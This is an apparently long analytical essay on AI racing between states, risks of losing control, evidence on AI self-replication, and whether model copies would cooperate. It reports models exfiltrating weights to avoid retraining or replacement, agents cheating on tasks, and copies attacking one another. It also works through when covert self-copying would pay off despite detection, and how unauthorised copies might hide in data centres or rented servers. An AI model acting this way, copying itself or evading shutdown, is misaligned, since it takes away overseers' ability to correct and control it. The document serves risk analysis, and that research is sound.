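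Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made a prominent case for racing in 2024, argued that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to make its AI safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China to wait while the United States pulls ahead, and then either accept American terms or lose a war that does only acceptable damage to the United States. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to give up some of its lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. That would leave some time for safety work, but American companies might use it up competing with one another.

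Others who favour racing say safety researchers need the most advanced models, both to study and to help with their research, so slowing down would gain little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next arrives.

The most common reply is that China will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if that were certain. In one version of their model, a country gets a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on their further claims that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that agreements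 with inspection and penalties can change the payoffs. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which doesn't fit a consistent policy of racing.

### The conquistadors

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a much-debated test of whether a small force with better technology can take over a far larger society. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a history textbook, describes how Francisco Pizarro's men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa despite his army of about 40,000 nearby. Historians' explanations for the victories of a few hundred Spaniards include their boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within the empires.

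If guns and horses were not the main cause of the Spanish conquests, the conquests are weaker evidence that a modest lead in AI might be enough to take over the world. Another Macmillan textbook chapter, *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, attributes the fall of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, as much to smallpox as to Spanish arms and strategy. Smallpox also reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed an emperor and his heir, and two surviving sons then fought a civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans made few large conquests inland until the late nineteenth century.

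One answer is that disease can't account for such uneven odds. If an empire outnumbers its invaders by 10,000 to one and loses nine-tenths of its strength to smallpox, the invaders still face odds of 1,000 to one. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command and food supply, leaving it with much less than a tenth of its former strength. Afonso de Albuquerque's conquests are better evidence for the importance of technology and strategy. By 1513, he had seized several important ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers at a time and no help from disease. But ports are easier to hold from the sea than an inland empire is.

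The conquests suggest that an invader can win without being stronger than everyone else combined if its opponents are divided or in chaos. They are much weaker evidence about a stable country that expects an attack. The Spaniards also had many local allies. After Tenochtitlán fell, Hernán Cortés asserted Spanish authority over the peoples who had fought beside him, as the second Macmillan chapter recounts. In Grace's reading group, Kokotajlo argued that AI could take over in a similar way, by advising one side in a war between human factions and ending up in charge.

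### Would the project win, or its AI?

A project that builds superintelligence could end up under its control, just as Cortés's allies came under Spanish rule after helping him defeat the Aztecs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a person or group has a decisive strategic advantage only while they control the AI that provides that advantage. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce an overwhelmingly powerful system and leave no country with an advantage.

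Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" for a country in an AI race. The country might be overtaken, provoke a war, or reach superintelligence first and lose control of it. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that an AI beyond human control might be at the top.

Racing can raise a project's chance of finishing first without raising its chance of finishing first with an AI it can control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful project has a 40 per cent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of controlling its AI. Its chance of doing both is 36 per cent. Cutting corners might raise the first chance to 60 per cent and lower the second to 60 per cent, which would leave the chance of both at 36 per cent. But the chance that the project finishes first with an AI it can't control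 would rise from 4 to 24 per cent.

An uncontrolled AI might also find it easier to dominate than the project would. Mateusz notes that a system could be capable of taking over or badly disrupting civilisation but unable to give one country reliable dominance by morally acceptable means. A government may refuse to use a weapon that would kill millions of people, including its own citizens, while an AI that didn't value those lives wouldn't have that reason to refuse.

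A project could lose control even to AI that does as people ask. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this as a catastrophic risk. Companies, armies and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI because those that didn't would fall behind. Eventually people might have no real influence over the result, and the project might be unable to run anything without the AI it still owned.

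## Would a capable AI make copies of itself?

Developers already run many copies of their models and would surely do the same with a more capable AI. It is much less certain whether such an AI would copy itself without an instruction from its operator. By October 2026, several models had done most or all of the technical work of copying themselves in tests on poorly protected machines. But researchers had usually told them to, so these results are evidence of ability rather than motive.

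### How many copies could a developer run?

Even without knowing a model's size, we can estimate how many copies its training chips could run afterwards. Language models process text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A model with N weights needs about 6N arithmetic operations to process one token in training but only about 2N when it is running, because training also requires calculating how to adjust every weight.

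Suppose the developer trains the model on D tokens in T seconds. The chips then perform 6ND/T operations a second. A copy that processes s tokens a second needs 2Ns operations a second, so

number of copies = (6ND/T) / (2Ns) = 3D/(Ts)

If a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens over 90 days, the chips used to train it could run about 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. That speed is roughly 450 words a minute, about three times as fast as most people talk. The model's size cancels out because a larger model takes more computation to run but also needs more chips to train in the same time.

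The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it. They are usually less efficient at running it, because writing one token at a time leaves them idle while data arrives from memory. Each copy also needs memory for the record of its own task, which limits how many long tasks a chip can handle at once. Agents also read a lot. If an agent processes nine tokens of files and web pages for every token it writes, and still writes ten a second, the same chips can run only about 58,000 copies. Customers and the next training run will need some of the chips too. But better software can reduce the computing time each token takes, and a company may own many more chips than it used for one training run. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

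Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) estimates the total work the copies could do instead of their number. It calculates that the developer of a hypothetical model trained in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 0.4 million to 10 million. The formula gives a similar scale. If the developer uses as much computation to run the model as it used to train it, the copies can process 3D tokens, or 45 trillion in the example. One copy working 2,000 hours a year at ten tokens a second processes 72 million tokens a year, so the copies would do about 625,000 working years of work in 90 days.

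Copies of one model would not make as much progress as human researchers would in the same number of years of work. The copies are likely to have many of the same ideas and make the same mistakes, and they would have to share chips with experiments.

### Why copying would serve many goals

The usual argument for self-replication is that an AI might copy itself to achieve some other goal, even if it had no desire to reproduce. An agent with a long task is more likely to complete it if it survives longer, controls more resources and is harder to shut down. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group Palisade, traces this idea partly to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that many different final goals would give an AI these same intermediate goals.

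Copying itself would help an AI pursue many different goals. Suppose an AI has to find every error in a large archive of land records. Two copies can check twice as many records in a week, and if someone deletes one, the other can carry on. The same reasoning applies if the task is to cure a disease or make money. Having spare copies could help even if each one is fragile. If each copy independently has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a month, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five will. In practice the chance would be lower, because a defender who found one copy would start looking for others.

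Training might also give an AI a motive to copy itself, even if it has no interest in survival. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode about whether AI agents could run without permission inside AI companies, the presenter argues that developers reward agents for pursuing their tasks aggressively, or at least for convincing the developer that they have succeeded. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An agent with this habit might take computing power without asking if it ran short. However, cheating on a test is a much smaller step than setting up a hidden copy, so this is weak evidence that an agent would copy itself.

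### Why an AI might hold back

Many tasks give an AI no lasting reason to copy itself. Once an agent has translated a letter, for example, it has no use for a second copy and no reason to guard against being switched off. The argument for copying holds only if the AI has a goal that is still unfinished when the operator would stop it, and cares about that goal more than about staying within its permissions. An agent that only wants more labour may also have an easier way to get it, since many agent systems already let one agent start others with the operator's approval.

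An agent that tries to copy itself also risks being detected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it makes no copy. A hidden copy would raise this to 99 per cent, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the operator notices the attempt and shuts everything down. Trying to copy itself would therefore lower the agent's overall chance of finishing to about 69 per cent, so it should not try. But if the operator is about to replace the agent and it has only a 10 per cent chance of finishing otherwise, the same attempt would raise its chance to about 69 per cent, and it would do much better to try.

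An AI considering whether to copy itself could not assume that a copy with identical weights would be an ally. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model ran on separate virtual machines. Each had to convert a shared program into a different programming language, so they could not all succeed, and they deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Such malware need not contain an AI model, so this is not evidence that Claude copied itself. Copies with the same task could also diverge as they gathered different information.

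### Attempts without a direct order

Air and colleagues cite several experiments in which AI systems sometimes tried to copy themselves when nobody had directly told them to. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developer would replace them. After Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of computers and were under operational pressure.

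The first two experiments resemble the case where the gamble is worth taking, because the model had reason to expect replacement or unwelcome retraining. But the researchers created these situations to see whether the behaviour was possible, so the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Air and colleagues add that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the models' measured ability rose steeply. They conclude that current systems may not have a lasting motivation to replicate.

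### Tests of ability, 2024 to 2025

The first widely reported claim of success came from researchers at Fudan University in China, who announced in 2024 that AI had crossed a "red line" by copying itself. They tested one model from Meta and one from Alibaba, each with about 70 billion parameters (weights). According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in 50 per cent of ten trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90 per cent. The models dealt with problems such as missing files and conflicting programs. With only ten trials, a measured rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 81 per cent.

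The main criticism is that the models were instructed to copy themselves. In one scenario, the researchers told the model to copy itself and have the copy do the same. In the other, they set it up to detect an approaching shutdown and copy itself first, so even this apparent self-preservation was part of its instructions. BGR also notes that the paper had not been peer-reviewed and that the models depended on software tools the researchers supplied. The experiment therefore showed that a model could install software whose files were already available to it. Air and colleagues report that in 2025 Pan and colleagues reached 70 per cent success with a 32-billion-parameter model, again after giving it direct access to the target machine.

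AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, breaks replication into separate skills. Its 20 groups of tasks test whether a model can obtain weights and computing power, use them to set up a copy, and keep the copy running. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and another is to buy time on a cloud computing service. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) follows 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

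Models did best on the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and worst at setting up a copy and keeping access to the machine. To replicate in practice, a model would have to complete every stage in a row without anyone noticing. A system with a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The tasks were also simpler than the real ones, and AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

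As these abilities improved, two leading companies gave them less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, demoted it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the abilities it tracks before a release to a research category, so this ability no longer delays releases.

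### Breaking in and installing a copy

Palisade's tests, published in May 2026, combined hacking with replication. Air and colleagues told an agent to break into a deliberately weak server and install a full working copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. These are the results for a single target, leaving out runs in which the agent refused:

| Agent | Model it copied | Successful runs | Success rate |
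|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
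| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they copied Qwen, an open model. An AI that installs a different model gains a helper, but that helper was trained differently and may have different goals. The 81 per cent figure therefore measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 can break into an easy target and install a model, and only the Qwen results are literally self-replication.

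The Claude models improved mostly at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs but left a working copy in only 6. Opus 4.6 was much better at transferring the large files and getting the copy to run. Smaller open models also improved. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters succeeded in none of its 25 runs, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 4 of 31.

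Leaving out refusals is reasonable in a test of ability, but it raises the success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in about 15 per cent of all runs. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 and succeeded in 7 per cent. These refusals would give some protection against an ordinary user who asked for such a copy, but less against a determined one. Users of open models can remove safety training, and the Qwen models sometimes complied when the researchers described the same task as a competition or a safety test.

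Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make more copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further human help. At each stage the new copy received the same instructions and attacked the next target. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In a more controlled series, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first stage, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The researchers started each later stage from a saved successful copy. A chain with only one attempt at each stage would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

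The test conditions favoured the agent. The researchers gave it the address of its target, and each target had one known type of weakness and no monitoring or other layers of defence. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who described such environments as "like soft jelly in many cases" and expected the agent to do worse against a company with even moderate monitoring. Euronews (2026) notes that many computer viruses can already copy themselves, and that the Palisade team believed its contribution was to show an AI model exploiting weaknesses to do so. Ordinary viruses are far smaller and easier to move, but an AI can work out a different approach for each machine. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a prototype, from a team including University of Toronto researchers, that uses the chips of infected computers to run the model planning its spread.

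### Could small models spread on household devices?

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to replicate without data-centre chips, on devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. They expected a population of these copies to be slow but hard to shut down, because it would have no central machine to turn off.

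Their evidence came from three separate experiments. In the first, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In the second, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes, and it wrote 0.39 tokens a second. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* prices the boxes at about $55 each, so the set cost around $825. At that speed, a thousand-word answer would take nearly an hour.

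The third experiment tested copying across a network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. An agent running GLM-5.2, a large open model, set up a working model on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other. No other open model in the test completed the sequence by itself. But GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a ninetieth of its size, rather than a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server throughout, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

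The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system. He said that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. He has a good case on self-replication and hacking. GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, and the imitation devices accepted connections without a login, which the researchers said made the result an upper bound on success in the real world. His point about agency is less convincing, because the agent completed a long sequence of steps across several machines without a person directing each one.

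The researchers' warning assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate. If they do, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026, though the Dispute Index notes that they call this a rough estimate. A 26-billion-parameter model would have to do the work of one nearly 30 times its size. Small models can already complete many of the individual steps, but they make mistakes when combining them, and progress on short tests may not carry over to long sequences. AISI found a similar difference in 2025, when open models were about four months behind closed ones on a general index but up to eight months behind on METR's longer tasks. The forecast may therefore be somewhat early, though small models would still gain the ability later if the trend continued.

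### What would limit a population of copies?

After escaping, the copies would still need computers to run on and some way to keep them. Air and colleagues describe METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" as concerning agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. A population of copies has to do both at once, and trying to get more resources can make the copies easier to find.

Moving a model's weights takes time. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, so transferring them would take about 16 minutes at one gigabit a second, or 13 hours on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. A one-terabyte model would take more than two hours on the fast connection and over four days on the slow one. Security experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that moving files of this size through a monitored company network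 would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them thought a system as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because it needs so much computing power.

Air and colleagues accept that detection is possible but think it may come too late. Large data transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI. Each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while one security company put the median time for an organisation to detect an intrusion at ten days. But that figure covers attacks in general, and somebody might notice a program that takes over expensive chips much sooner than a quiet theft of documents, because it would interrupt other work and raise electricity use.

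Suitable computers are also scarce. The larger Qwen model needs two high-end data-centre chips, and the 27-billion-parameter one needs a single older chip. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have such chips, are reachable from the internet and are easy to break into. They did not test whether an agent could find any. Household devices are far more common, but like the TV boxes, they would have to work in groups and would run very slowly.

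A population could rent computers instead of stealing them, but it would then need an income. The two chips for the larger Qwen model rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or about $44,000 to $70,000 a year if they run all the time. A thousand such pairs would cost at least $44 million a year. One pair can work on several tasks at once, so each copy would cost less. The 27-billion-parameter model would cost only about $9,000 to $18,000 a year per chip. But agents without a legal identity would have to earn the money, pass identity checks and keep their accounts open. Cloud companies could close those accounts, and banks could freeze the payments. Stealing computers avoids the rent, but their owners can reclaim them.

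For a population to grow, each copy must on average make more than one successful new copy before someone removes it. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33 per cent success rate, that would take more than three attempts. At the larger model's 9 per cent rate at the second stage of its chain, it would take at least 12, or about nine hours if each attempt took 45 minutes. Nine hours is well within ten days, but the copy would also have to find a dozen suitable machines and avoid discovery after its failed attempts. Defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy if they remove copies faster than the copies can replace themselves, although a small number might survive for a long time on neglected machines.

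Even a fairly successful population of copies would have much less computing power than a leading developer. A thousand stolen servers with two chips each would provide 2,000 chips, a fiftieth of the 100,000 that a company might have in one data centre. An AI that secretly ran extra copies inside such a data centre would avoid most of these limits. The weights and chips are already there, the company pays for the electricity, and a few hundred unauthorised copies might be hard to spot among hundreds of thousands of legitimate ones. The company could still cut the power, but it would first have to notice the copies and be willing to interrupt its own work.

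## Would the copies be one mind, a society or rivals?

Copies of one model start with the same skills and habits, but they could become rivals, partners or parts of a single mind. Which they become depends on whether they have the same goal, what each would give up for it, how much information they have in common, and whether their decisions are compatible.

### A scale from rivals to a group mind

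Suppose a hundred copies of a model work in one data centre. If they are rivals, each pursues its own goals and helps another only when it gains from helping. If they form a society, they still have separate goals, but rules, trade and reputation let them work together. In a superorganism, each copy puts the group's goals before its own survival. In a group mind, the copies' memories, beliefs and decisions are so closely integrated that it makes more sense to describe them as one agent than as a hundred.

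| Test | Rivals | Society | Superorganism | Group mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a copy let its own task suffer if another copy's task gains more? | No | If rules or payment make it worthwhile | Yes | Yes |
| Will it accept deletion for the group's sake? | No | Only on terms it agreed to | Yes | Yes |
| Does what one copy learns reach the others? | Rarely | When it chooses to share | Often, but not always | Yes, routinely |
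| Do decisions by different copies fit together? | Only by chance | Where common rules apply | On the main goals | Yes |

Members of a group can share knowledge without sharing goals. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a case, for example, may read the same files. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine merged minds that have traded or stolen almost all of one another's knowledge and differ only in their ultimate goals. Conversely, soldiers in an army may be willing to die for the same cause but know little about what other units have seen.

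### The case for unity

Shulman argues that workers who don't mind being deleted would be economically valuable. An employer could save an emulated person at their most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete it afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. The employer could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would cooperate with this, while copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape. Once competition had pushed wages down to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage in output would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

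Deletion would also help keep the group loyal. Its organisers could test a saved copy exhaustively, run as many copies of it as they needed, and replace each one before its experiences changed its values. Shulman imagines armies and police forces staffed this way. He also describes a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Such losses would be a disaster for people who value their own lives, but a superorganism could treat them as ordinary deletion and replace the dead once it had built new hardware.

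Shulman suggests several motives for accepting deletion. An emulation might see being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other emulations might accept deletion for the sake of a cause. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to make them care about one another. If A is about to split into B and C and wants both to do well, A is more likely to get its wish if B and C look after each other.

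Shulman's (2010) Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to intelligent software in general. Part of the argument already applies to language models. A developer starts every conversation from the same weights and can discard the record afterwards, so it can reset copies without their consent. But selection works differently, because an AI company decides which models to keep and will usually choose those that sell and follow instructions. Loyalty among copies would spread only if it came with something the company wanted, or if the company didn't notice it.

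A superorganism can still consist of many separate minds. Sotala and Valpola argue that two minds could become one if their brains were connected as the two halves of a single brain are, by 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. In their view, surgery that cuts these fibres leaves two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge and preferences. Partial connections are also possible. A light one would pass information occasionally, while a deeper one might give several simultaneous trains of thought a single memory, so a group mind could work on many things at once.

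Merging two minds could reveal connections that neither would know to look for. An economist and a physicist might have to explain their fields to each other at length before noticing that two problems were related, and they would need a reason to start. A merged mind could notice the relation immediately. Merging could also prevent free-riding, where members of a group do less than their share because they expect others to do the work. Sotala and Valpola wrote mainly about human brains, but they expected merging to become a more straightforward computer-science problem once the minds were software.

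Dwarkesh Patel applied similar ideas to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn, perhaps by reading their summaries, exchanging internal representations with them or editing its own weights. Patel expects such a company to avoid the usual conflict between employees' interests and the company's, and to run much more like the product of a single mind. He is only 25 per cent confident in the overall picture.

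Bostrom similarly suggested in *Superintelligence* that a collective superintelligence might become a single intellect if its parts grew more and more integrated, though it could also remain a society.

### The case for a society

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agreed that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that shared values are necessary or sufficient for it. He wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". For example, if ten copies want to search ten archives without a way to divide the work, and each chooses an archive at random, they will search about six and a half on average. If they all reason alike and start with the first on the list, they will search only one. Their similarity makes the problem worse, but a simple rule, such as numbering the copies, would solve it.

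Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of Shulman's gains more easily. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them. Applying the same rights among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

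He also pointed out that evolution and human organisations tend to produce strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. A team usually shares more values than a nation does. This is useful evidence about what has worked so far, but people in a nation have different genes and upbringings, while copies of a model begin with the same weights. The pattern may therefore overstate how hard it is to give copies the same values at the start.

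It is better evidence about how hard it would be to keep the copies the same. Hanson argued that parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and that finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources. Copies of today's language models differ mainly because they have different instructions and records, but copies that kept learning from their work would diverge more.

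In *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), the copies of one emulated person form a "clan". Members trust their clan more than people today trust their families or identical twins. The clan borrows money, negotiates over jobs and takes legal responsibility for its members, and it tries to keep them from arguing or competing with one another. But the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages, and they have to live alongside one another. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate city and company politics, and nepotism to be such a problem that emulations will need strong policies against it.

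Hanson's emulations would be comfortable with temporary copies that finish a task and then end, and would see this as choosing not to remember part of their lives. His society therefore passes a version of the deletion test, although its members still have separate jobs, friends and property. Hanson and Shulman disagree mainly about how widely copies would cooperate. Hanson accepts that copies trained for the same kind of work would find it easier to share values and could coordinate somewhat better, but he sees no reason to expect this to produce a superorganism that covers a whole civilisation.

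In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) also expects a society at first, but a harsher one. He imagines a virtual world of agents that cooperate and compete for limited computing power. Agents that want more computing power tend to get it and spread, so they eventually make up most of the population. They limit their hostility only when it serves their interests, as countries do when they gain more from trade than from war.

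Hutter suggests that a society able to stop rule-breakers quickly might replace competition with global collaboration, perhaps under a single government that allowed little privacy or freedom. Such a society might be better thought of as one organism or a collective mind. But he warns that a society that produces only conformists may limit creativity. He also doubts that adding members always improves a group's decisions. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but a colony a million times larger wouldn't necessarily be more intelligent still.

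Shulman, Hanson and Hutter's arguments all depend on competition for computers, which is much weaker if a company or government decides which copies run. The owner could then choose how the copies are organized. It might want a tightly integrated group for one project and isolated copies for another, especially if they handle confidential information from different customers.

### Why the same weights don't guarantee the same aims

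The same goal can mean different things in different copies. Two copies that want "the archive finished" want the same result, but two that want "my section of the archive to get a high score" want different results, because "my" refers to a different section for each copy. Similarly, "I want to win" gives two chess players opposite aims.

Suppose the copies, A and B, share a supply of chips. Ten more hours of computing would raise A's chance of finishing its section from 90 to 92 per cent, or B's chance from 50 to 70 per cent. A should give B the hours if both want the whole archive finished, but keep them if each cares only about its own section. In that case, A might also hide its mistakes from B, and B might exaggerate them to make its own section look better.

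A commenter on Hanson's post made the same point about superorganisms. If every emulation believes that the individual is paramount, that shared value keeps them from forming a superorganism. The members of a superorganism must value the group more than themselves, but they can disagree about many other things.

It is hard to know which kind of goal a language model has, if it has any lasting goal at all. Developers often train a model by scoring its attempts at tasks one at a time. This might give the model the goal of finishing tasks or of getting high scores for its own attempts. Both goals could produce the same behaviour while the model works alone, and the difference would show only when helping another copy would lower its own score.

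Experiments so far suggest that a model can act either on its own copy's assignment or to protect the weights or values it shares with other copies, but they don't show which it would do in ordinary use. The three Claude copies with incompatible assignments attacked one another despite their common origin. When models tried to copy out their weights before retraining or replacement, the conversation would have ended anyway, so they were more likely protecting the weights or values than that particular copy.

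### When should a copy expect its twin to cooperate?

Even copies with self-regarding goals might cooperate if each expected the other to think alike. Suppose two copies share a computer, and each can either keep to its share of the memory or grab more. Each copy cares only about its own points:

| | Other copy shares | Other copy grabs |
|---|---|---|
| This copy shares | 3 | 0 |
| This copy grabs | 5 | 1 |

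As in the prisoner's dilemma between two racing countries, each copy gets more points by grabbing, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both share than if they both grab.

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action that will cause the best result. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, so each should grab, and two identical copies that reason this way will get 1 point each. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what will happen and chooses the action with the best expected result. If the copies have the same weights and inputs, and chance plays no part, they will make the same choice. A copy can then expect 3 points if it shares and 1 if it grabs, so each should share. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called cooperation on this basis "superrationality". Philosophers still disagree about which theory is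 right, and whether identical copies cooperate depends on how they reason.

The case for sharing doesn't require the copies to be perfectly similar. Let p be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice as this one, whichever choice this one makes. Sharing brings 3p points on average, and grabbing brings p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. On the evidential view, a copy should share if 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, so p must be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If being the only copy to grab brought 10 points instead of 5, p would have to be above 10/12, or about 83 per cent.

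This reasoning is weaker when the copies have different inputs. One copy may have an urgent deadline, or have read that the other cheated last week. Suppose the same reasoning decides both choices if their situations are similar enough, and otherwise the other copy is equally likely to share or grab. With the original points, p is above 71 per cent only if the chance that their situations are similar enough is at least 43 per cent. If that chance is only 30 per cent, p is 65 per cent, and each copy should expect more points from grabbing.

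Random choices complicate this further. Suppose each copy independently shares 90 per cent of the time. They will make the same choice 82 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold. But whatever one copy chooses, the other is still 90 per cent likely to share. A copy deciding what tendency to have could reasonably expect its twin to adopt the same one. They would then get 3 points each if both always share, compared with an average of 2.25 if both share half the time.

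The reasoning also becomes less clear when the copies have different roles. If one is buying a house and the other is selling it, they don't face the same choice. They might still both follow a general policy such as honesty, if each would have chosen it before learning its role. A copy also needs a way to recognize other copies. If it shares with anything that sounds like itself, an outsider can imitate it, grab the memory and get 5 points.

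Copies can also cooperate without thinking alike. They can punish cheating, build reputations or ask an operator to enforce an agreement, as in Hanson's contracts. If both copies value their total points, there is no dilemma. The total is 6 if both share, 5 if only one grabs and 2 if both grab, so sharing gives a higher total whether the other copy shares or grabs.

### Three consistent copies, one inconsistent group

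Copies with the same goal still have to combine their beliefs. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group counts as an agent only if it has beliefs and goals, acts on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent. A group that decides by majority vote can end up with inconsistent beliefs even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

Suppose three copies are deciding whether to release a program. They agree that they should release it only if it is secure (P) and customers need it now (Q). Each has read different reports, and they vote as follows:

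| | P: secure | Q: needed now | P and Q: release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group has concluded that the program is secure, that customers need it now, and that these two claims aren't both true, even though no copy made a mistake in logic.

An outsider could exploit the contradiction. Suppose the group will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the majority view on a question is correct. The outsider sells it one ticket on P, another on Q and a third against "P and Q", for $2.10 in total. At most two of these views can be true, so the group loses at least 10 cents.

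How often this happens depends on how much the copies disagree. If three copies each judge P and Q independently, with even chances of yes and no, the majority contradicts itself in this way about 9 per cent of the time. As the group grows, the figure approaches 25 per cent. Copies of a language model would probably agree more often, because they share weights and often read the same material. If all three always agreed, the majority would never contradict itself, but three votes would give no more information than one.

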